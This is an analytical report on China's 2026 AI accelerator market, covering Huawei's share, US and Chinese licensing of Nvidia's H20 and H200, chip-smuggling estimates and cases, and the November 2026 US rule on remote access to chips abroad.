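Huawei deliberately gave the 950PR weaker memory because it designed the chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Prefill depends mainly on processing power. A second version, the 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of 2026, has the same processor and 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth. If all 64 Huawei cards were 950DTs, the company's share of bandwidth against H20s would rise to 64%, the same as its share of cards.

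### Shares by money

Measuring by revenue gives yet another share, because prices don't follow TPP closely. Bernstein forecast that Huawei's accelerator revenue would be $12 billion in 2026, and Huawei was on course to ship 1.14 million cards, which suggests a price of about $10,500 a card. In a market of 64 such cards and 36 H200s at $27,000 each, Chinese companies would take 41% of the revenue. If the 36 were H20s at $13,500 each, they would take 58%.

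Buyers paid more for the H20 than its processing power alone would justify, probably because of its fast memory and Nvidia's CUDA software. Counting H20s by processing power instead of money therefore makes the domestic share higher.

Published figures for the value of the market are too inconsistent to establish the actual share. The November article on 中金在线 says that GPUs make up 89% of China's AI chip market. But it also puts the whole market at 447.4 billion yuan in 2026 and the GPU market at 129 billion, which would make the GPU share 29%. It also cites IDC's count, in which GPUs were 49% of the units shipped in the first half. The article seems to combine sources with different definitions of "GPU".

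## Whether Nvidia can sell in China

To sell an advanced accelerator in China, Nvidia needs the US government to license the export and the Chinese government to allow the import. TrendForce's forecast that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of the market assumes that at least one of these governments will keep most foreign high-end chips out in 2026.

BIS, the US export-control agency, publishes rules on which chips need a licence and how it will judge applications. China has no comparable public procedure for AI chips. Chinese officials tell companies what they may buy, and customs officers release or hold shipments, so most of what outsiders know about Chinese approvals comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

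| Period | Chip | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales of the chip in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | No licence needed | Imports allowed | $4.6 billion in the final quarter |
| May to July 2025 | H20 | Licence required; first ones issued in July | Imports allowed | None |
| August to October 2025 | H20 | A few buyers licensed | Companies urged not to buy | About $50 million |
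| January to April 2026 | H200 | Case-by-case review | Imports held up | None |
| May to July 2026 | H200 | Ten buyers approved | Small quantities admitted | Under $890 million |
| August to October 2026 | H200 | Ten buyers approved | Small quantities admitted | About $2.4 billion |

### How the H20 lost both permissions

The American controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling in China by slowing the links on its best products. BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping link speed from the test. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) was just below the new rules' threshold of 2,400 for that kind of chip.

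In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with China, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China; third-quarter results beat expectations"). Nvidia, which had built up stock for Chinese customers, took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

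Washington started issuing licences in July 2025, and a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers received them. Even so, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that month (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*). In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said at the end of the month that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment. The payment's legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

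Fortune (2025) reported that Kress argued "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy". Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

By then the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials later urged companies not to buy it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had also told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits.

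Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under license by late October 2025, according to Game Industry Library. At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, that would be about 3,300 to 4,200 cards. Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). These causes are hard to separate because Beijing was discouraging purchases while Huawei was improving its products. But Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in a single quarter earlier that year, and competition alone is unlikely to have removed nearly all of that demand within six months.

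The April 2025 licence requirement also covered the MI308, AMD's chip for the Chinese market. AMD later obtained licences and reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, almost eight times Nvidia's licensed H20 sales up to October. It expected only about $100 million the next quarter. AMD could also apply to export the much stronger MI325X. It does not seem to have filled the gap Nvidia left. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 leaves only about 40,000 cards for AMD and all smaller foreign suppliers combined.

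### American permission for the H200

On 8 December 2025, several weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Under the BIS rule that followed in January 2026, each licence requires an independent US laboratory to test the chips and the exporter to certify that American customers have enough supply. Shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

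The US government takes a share of the revenue from H200 sales to China through a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States before sending them to China, so the government can charge a 25% import tariff, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Taxing imports avoids the constitutional problem with the earlier 15% plan.

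Beijing's response was inconsistent. In mid-January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring H200s into the country. Two weeks later Reuters reported that the government had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for large internet companies. Nvidia nevertheless shipped no H200s to China until the quarter that began in late April.

In May 2026, the month Trump visited China, Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In mid-July, Kessler, the US export-control official, said deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin.

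Also in July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the government wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, describes the report. Such a quota would give Chinese AI developers some help with training, where domestic chips are weakest, while reserving most of the inference market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

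### The autumn sales and the November halt

When TrendForce called successful H200 shipments to China "highly uncertain" on 10 August, a few of the chips had already arrived. Two weeks later, Nvidia reported results for the quarter that ended on 26 July. H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia (2026) assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the next quarter.

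Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in that quarter, which ended on 25 October. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the figure to the chief financial officer's written commentary on the results. Hopper chips include both the H20 and the H200, so the total may include some H20s.

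Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the same figure on a call with investors on 17 November and added that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". AsiaOne reported that she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The remarks that news outlets quoted don't include a date for the last shipment, so Nvidia may have stopped before Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the previous week.

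Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its outlook for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption is weak evidence about future sales, much weaker than Kress's statement that shipments had stopped. Nvidia made the same assumption in August 2026 and then sold $2.4 billion there. It had also left the H20 out of its outlook in August 2025, and that time it sold almost nothing. Leaving China out makes little difference to the outlook, because the autumn sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and smaller than the margin of error in the new outlook, which is $130 billion plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion.

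TrendForce's judgement in August looks mostly right. Its December 2025 forecast implied that China would import about 650,000 foreign high-end chips in 2026, if the high-end market in 2025 was 1.36 million accelerators, as TrendForce's and DIGITIMES's figures together suggest. At the reported H200 price of about $27,000, Nvidia's licensed sales up to 25 October would come to at most about 122,000 cards, less than a fifth of the implied imports.

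The H200 sales still make up a good part of the foreign high-end chip sales that a 90% domestic share would allow. Together, the earlier quarter's shipments and the autumn sales could account for between half and two-thirds of that amount.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure. According to AsiaOne, one person said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and three said small quantities had entered mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

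If the figure is right, the Chinese government is holding back most of the supply. American export rules treat Hong Kong like the mainland, so anyone who legally shipped H200s there already had Washington's permission. The stockpile is also close in size to the 650,000 foreign chips that TrendForce's December forecast implied China would import in 2026, so most of those chips may already be in Hong Kong.

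The table shows how the domestic share of the high-end market would change if Beijing admitted H200s beyond the foreign chips that the 90% forecast already allows for. The lower figure in each range is based on 1.65 million Chinese chips, calculated from TrendForce's growth rate, and the higher one on DIGITIMES's forecast of 2.123 million.

| Additional H200s admitted | Domestic share of the high-end market |
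|---:|---:|
| None | 90% |
| 200,000, the most that The Information reported for the training quota | 81% to 83% |
| 600,000, the reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 68% to 72% |

These results assume that Chinese suppliers would sell as many chips as before. That is plausible while buyers can't get as many accelerators as they want. If imports replaced some Chinese sales, the domestic share would fall further.

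The reported stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would sell for about $16 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China up to late October were at most about $3.3 billion. Nvidia may still own most of the chips, in which case it would not yet have recorded them as sales. Distributors may have bought them through companies in other countries, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

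It also isn't clear that all the chips Nvidia sold have reached users on the mainland. If "several" companies means three to five, they received 30,000 to 50,000 H200s in total, well below the 89,000 that $2.4 billion would buy. Some of the rest may have gone to smaller buyers, and some may be in the Hong Kong stockpile.

The effect of the November halt depends on who owns the stockpile. If Nvidia owns the chips, it would have to resume shipments before Chinese companies could use them. If the customers or their distributors own them, Beijing could let the chips in without further shipments from Nvidia, provided the American licences were still valid.

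### Graphics cards that Nvidia can still export

The halt covers only licensed Hopper products. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with American export limits. AsiaOne reported that their combined list price was more than $35 billion, or about $11,700 a card.

These orders are worth almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales of the autumn quarter, and 3 million cards would be three-quarters of all the accelerators IDC counted in China in 2025. Nvidia might deliver only a fraction of the orders. The shortage may have inflated them, and in September 2025 Beijing told companies to stop buying a similar card.

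Even a fraction could noticeably change IDC's count, which probably includes many cards of this type. Nvidia's known shipments limit the domestic share of all cards to about 83% in 2026, and every 100,000 RTX Pro cards that arrive by the end of December would lower that limit by about two percentage points. Most of the effect would come in 2027, when Nvidia could recover part of its share of all accelerators in China. Chinese companies could still keep about 90% of the high-end market, because TrendForce's high-end category probably leaves out cards with graphics memory.

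The orders also make Nvidia's outlook harder to interpret. If Nvidia records RTX Pro cards as data-centre computing, the outlook implies that it expects to deliver none to China before February. The outlook could include some if Nvidia records them in its smaller Edge Computing division. That division's entire revenue was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October, and even if Nvidia delivered that much in cards every quarter, it would need more than a year to deliver $35 billion of them.

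### Whether licensed sales could resume

Nvidia has not explained the halt, but there are two main possibilities. Beijing may have stopped approving imports. The stockpile supports this explanation, since Nvidia would have little reason to send more chips to a warehouse. Alternatively, Nvidia may have decided that the sales were no longer worth the political risk in Washington. The announcement came days after Huang's resignation, which supports this explanation. Caixin took this view and described the new management as clearly more cautious about China. A shortage of H200s is a less likely cause if hundreds of thousands of them are waiting at the border.

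#### Washington

Huang had lobbied for the H200 arrangement for months and was its best-known defender. In April 2026 he said on a podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Opponents of the sales want to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers and preserve the American lead.

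Huang resigned while facing allegations about his personal relationships, including one with a suspected Chinese spy. His resignation brought Nvidia's sales to China under closer scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026). US officials were also asking whether Nvidia had knowingly helped restricted chips reach China. In the same week, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips abroad.

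Nvidia's board responded by setting up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company's trade compliance staff now report directly to it. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. He also ruled out reinstating Huang. Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing research institute, told Global Times that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law requires.

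Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, up 110% from a year earlier, so giving up about 2% of it would make little difference to the company's results. Nvidia's board is also trying to repair relations with Washington, which gives it good reason to accept the loss.

But the US government has its own reasons to let the sales continue. A 25% tariff would have raised up to $600 million on the autumn quarter's shipments. Trump announced the policy himself after talks with Xi, and he could use it in future negotiations, much as Caixin says he used the H20 licence requirement in 2025. China's Commerce Ministry complained in November that the latest American rules departed from a "consensus" between the two leaders, Tao and Chi reported. That suggests both governments still treat chip exports as something to bargain over. AsiaOne reported that the halt raised doubts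 about the future of the licensing arrangement, not that Washington had ended it.

#### Beijing

The Chinese government's position has changed less than Washington's. Since the summer of 2025 it has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips while letting some in, and it has never published the limits. Its main aims conflict, because it wants to guarantee customers for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers, but it also wants Chinese AI developers, who prefer Nvidia's chips for training, to keep up with their American rivals.

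Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, argued for holding out in the Global Times article. He said many inference tasks don't need high-end chips, and domestic ones can be cheaper where they perform well enough. He also argued that as more developers adapt their software to Chinese hardware, Nvidia will face tougher competition even if Washington later relaxes its controls. Global Times usually reflects official views, so its choice of experts is better evidence of the government's preferences than of the state of the market. The software argument is still strong, and it applies equally to internet companies that have adapted their models to their own chips.

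Shortages could lead Beijing to allow more Nvidia imports. If a lack of memory and the loss of access to foreign foundries keep domestic production below what the largest AI developers need, the government can quietly raise its H200 quota, then lower it again once Chinese output recovers.

#### Chinese buyers

Lack of demand does not seem to be the obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. At $27,000 each, the eight cards would cost $216,000, so buyers faced a very large premium even after allowing for the rest of the server.

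The price is a seller's asking price, reported by one unnamed person, and may be more than anyone paid. Rising memory prices could also explain part of the increase. But the price is consistent with the large foreign share of spending that executives planned in the Bloomberg Intelligence survey.

The halt is also a better guide to Nvidia's sales in 2026 than in 2027. New H200s must pass through US testing and customs before they go to China, so a decision in December to resume shipments would probably come too late to add many chips to the 2026 total. The stockpile in Hong Kong could cross the border much faster, so it is the main remaining risk to TrendForce's 2026 forecast. In 2027 there would be time for new licences, new shipments and a larger Chinese quota, so the halt alone is not enough reason to assume that Nvidia will stay out of China.

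## Nvidia chips that reach Chinese users by other routes

In May 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market was zero. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's outlook for the quarter to April had excluded all data-centre computing revenue from China. But IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in China between January and June, more than any other supplier's.

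Huang and IDC were probably talking about different products. Huang's "zero" makes sense if he meant the advanced data-centre chips that need an American licence. IDC counts accelerators of all kinds and did not break down its total by product.

### Where the 678,000 cards came from

Nvidia sold less than $890 million of licensed H200s to China by 26 July. At about $27,000 each, that is at most 33,000 cards, or 5% of IDC's total.

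Older stock could explain some of the rest. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is 1.2 million to 1.5 million cards. Distributors and server makers may have held some for months. But IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.67 million cards in the 12 months from July 2025, more than all the H20s China had imported, and most of the imported H20s had presumably gone to users long before 2026.

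Resale within China is not a separate source of chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there and that many dealers sell them openly. A resold card either was already in China, in which case IDC should not count it as a new shipment, or came from abroad as a licensed or smuggled chip.

Smuggling, meaning shipments into China that break American export law, supplies some chips, but probably too few. Epoch AI's median estimate is 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025, or about 140,000 per half-year. Even the top of its range, 751,000, would be only about 375,000 per half-year.

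That leaves weaker products that Nvidia can sell without a licence, mainly cards with graphics memory, which probably also made up most of its shipments in late 2025. China still provided 9% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Mills, although the H20 was shut out for most of that year. That figure also includes products such as gaming cards, so it is only indirect evidence of accelerator sales.

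| Possible source | Cards in January–June 2026 | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Licensed H200s | at most 33,000 | Nvidia's reported sales and a price of $27,000 |
| Smuggled chips | about 140,000 (55,000 to 375,000) | Half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
| Weaker products and leftover H20s | about 500,000 | What remains of the 678,000 |

The split assumes that smuggling continued at its 2025 rate and that IDC's count includes smuggled chips. If the count excludes them, weaker products and old stock would account for nearly all the cards. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, weaker products and old stock would still account for about 270,000 cards. Weaker products are therefore the most likely explanation for most of the count.

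### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. It gives a 90% probability that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The H100 is from the same generation as the H200 and has the same processing power but less memory.

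The estimate combines two calculations of the same quantity. One starts from chips that, according to indictments and news investigations, left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggled computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. This detection rate is the most important number in the calculation, and it is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

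The other calculation starts from the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 range widely, from 20 to 200 dealers and from a few hundred to more than ten thousand chips per dealer.

The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The two methods use different kinds of evidence, so their similar results support the estimate somewhat, but their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

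Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also searched online and found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. These figures are not independent of Epoch AI's, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's dealer calculation uses some of the same assumptions.

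Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled servers cost about $31,000 per chip, as in the largest American indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. That is about a fifth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for the two years, and it covers only the route through Malaysia. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

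### The main cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions covers about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that computing power, and no court has established the allegations in either case.

| Case | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, American server maker | Employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, many of them to China | US prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026 |
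| Megaspeed, Singapore cloud company | Some of its chips went to China | Under US investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia, Singapore cloud company | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation, involving about 10,000 chips | He has pleaded not guilty |
| Nvidia staff in Taiwan | Nine people smuggled B300 chips to China | Charged in Keelung in August 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s diverted, believed to have reached China | Plea deal |

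The Super Micro case is the best established in the table and also the smallest. Epoch AI reports that prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds circumstantial evidence. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of the servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

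China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) reports the Keelung case and describes all nine defendants as Nvidia employees, one of them a senior manager. Its account needs some caution because it calls these the first charges against individuals for violating the controls, although American prosecutors had brought the Super Micro charges five months earlier.

China Economic Review mentions a claim that DeepSeek trained models on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents show that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

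#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025, less than a third of Megaspeed's total.

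The suspicion of smuggling comes mainly from an audit in late 2025, when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 missing. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't give a number. Huang said the company had "counted every one".

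If Nvidia is right, the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Epoch's estimate of total smuggling would fall by less, because its model already includes some chance that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

In a separate and larger allegation, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, is a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. It is unclear how many of the chips Megaspeed bought. The 240,000 total is over half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, so if it is accurate, either one network handled most of the smuggling or Epoch AI's estimate is too low.

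Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he probably became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips were possibly being smuggled into China. He said he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting any. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire sees at least a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, because Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023 with no customers, no experience of running data centres and very little money. These facts gave Nvidia reason to ask more questions, but they don't show where the chips went.

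### What smuggling does to the domestic share

TrendForce does not say whether its forecast includes smuggled chips, but it probably excludes most of them. Its figures imply roughly 460,000 foreign high-end chips for 2025, of which H20s would account for 310,000 to 380,000. That would leave roughly 80,000 to 150,000 other chips, fewer than the 280,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in.

Adding smuggled chips to the forecast lowers the domestic share of chips, and lowers the domestic share of computing power much more. The calculation below starts from a high-end market in which Chinese companies supply 90% of the chips, with output between 1.65 million (implied by TrendForce) and 2.123 million (DIGITIMES). It treats every Chinese chip as a Huawei 950PR and every legal foreign chip as an H200, and assumes that smuggling in 2026 matches Epoch AI's low, median or high estimate for 2025.

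| Smuggled chips in 2026 | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Domestic share of chips | Domestic share of computing power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 90% | 82% |
| 110,000 | 189,000 | 85% to 86% | 69% to 72% |
| 280,000 | 480,000 | 78% to 80% | 56% to 60% |
| 751,000 | 1,289,000 | 64% to 68% | 36% to 41% |

Smuggling adds a lot of computing power because smugglers concentrate on the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. Smuggling could well have been lower in 2026, since investigators disrupted several large operations. But even if TrendForce's forecast came true, it would still overstate the share of China's new computing power that comes from domestic chips.

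### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting time on servers in another country. It sends its data and programs over the network and gets back a trained model. Market counts for China record chips delivered in the country, so they exclude this computing.

Chinese customers could generally rent Nvidia chips located abroad legally until November 2026. In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stayed in an approved country and the customer received no hardware or controlled software, so legally nothing was exported. The chips' owner and its ultimate parent company had to be based outside China.

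That condition can be hard to apply. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, so a nominally Singaporean company depended heavily on its largest Chinese customer.

Nobody has published a firm figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify it when it announced the new rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available for rent. That is an upper limit on what China could use, and it is far above any plausible estimate of what China does use.

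Grunewald's more useful estimate is that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that was slightly more than half of the total, the smuggled and rented chips came to slightly less than 1.2 million. Subtracting the 660,000 smuggled leaves at most about 540,000 rented.

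This figure combines two authors' estimates made seven months apart, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. As a rough check, if the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed were as powerful on average as Epoch AI believes the missing ones were, they equalled about 190,000 H100s. Some of the chips may not have served Chinese customers, but a national total of several hundred thousand is plausible.

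In processing power, 540,000 H100s equal about 1.07 million of Huawei's 950PR chips. That is between half and two-thirds of the high-end accelerators Chinese companies are likely to ship in 2026.

### The November rule on remote access

BIS issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Its stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule has two main parts besides the limits on foreign foundries.

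**Data centres that serve Chinese companies.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with an ultimate parent there. The same rule applies if the data centre serves companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, because it applies to supplying the chips rather than to renting out their computing power. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without fully reversing it.

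"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. For a data centre with H200s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers of eight chips each, and the chips would cost roughly $20 million. With B200s, the limit is about 330 chips. The limit allows experiments and modest inference, but not a training run on thousands of chips. Megaspeed's 86,000 chips would be more than a hundred times the limit.

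Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as one. It also applies if an operator imports chips for another purpose and later gives Chinese customers access to them. Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users, are exempt. The exemption could matter to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems outside China.

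Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Existing rentals can therefore continue through the end of 2026, so the rule will hardly affect what Chinese developers can use this year.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in these countries, while local operators such as Megaspeed must apply for a licence. This part of the rule is aimed at smuggling as much as renting, since several of the largest alleged diversions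 went through these countries.

#### How strictly Washington will apply it

The outcome depends on licensing decisions, and the government seems divided about them. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. McGuire said this showed that the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, had resisted it "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If he is right, the department that opposed the rule now judges the applications. It could approve more of them than the Treasury and the National Security Council would like, although the Megaspeed scandal makes leniency politically risky.

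Companies can also try to change the rule by submitting comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the definition of linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute. The firm also thinks the rule's claims about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal are open to challenge.

### Whether the rule will favour Chinese chips

The argument that cutting off Chinese developers' access to rented Nvidia chips would help Huawei extends one that Huang made for years. He said that export controls forced Nvidia to hand a Chinese market worth $50 billion to Huawei, 凤凰网 reported. Developers who train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia keep writing software for CUDA, and losing that access would give them a strong reason to adapt to Huawei's CANN.

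Supporters of the rule give more weight to the computing power China would lose. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule would help protect America's lead in AI, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). On this view, some extra demand for Huawei is acceptable because Beijing is promoting domestic chips anyway.

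Both sides are probably right about different periods. Chinese suppliers could not replace most of the rented computing power in 2027, even if every customer wanted them to, because it equals about a million Huawei chips and the suppliers already have more orders than they can fill. The likely short-term result is longer waits and higher prices.

Over several years the extra demand should help Chinese suppliers more, since it gives them customers for any capacity they add. How much they can add depends partly on US export controls. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for chipmaking lithography. Chinese foundries need these machines to expand their advanced production, so the ban would make it harder for domestic chips to meet the extra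 demand.

The rule could lower the measured domestic share. Counts of the Chinese market exclude chips rented abroad, so losing access to them would leave the foreign total unchanged. But the loss would give Beijing more reason to admit H200s for training, and those would count as foreign sales. According to BIS, the January 2026 licensing terms already require Chinese buyers of such chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

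#### China's objection

The day after BIS issued the rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), meaning that the United States was applying its laws to business between other countries. The rule does restrict what a Malaysian data centre with American chips can sell to a Chinese customer. The US government says the chips remain subject to its export rules wherever they are, and that Chinese companies were using them to obtain computing power they could not legally buy.

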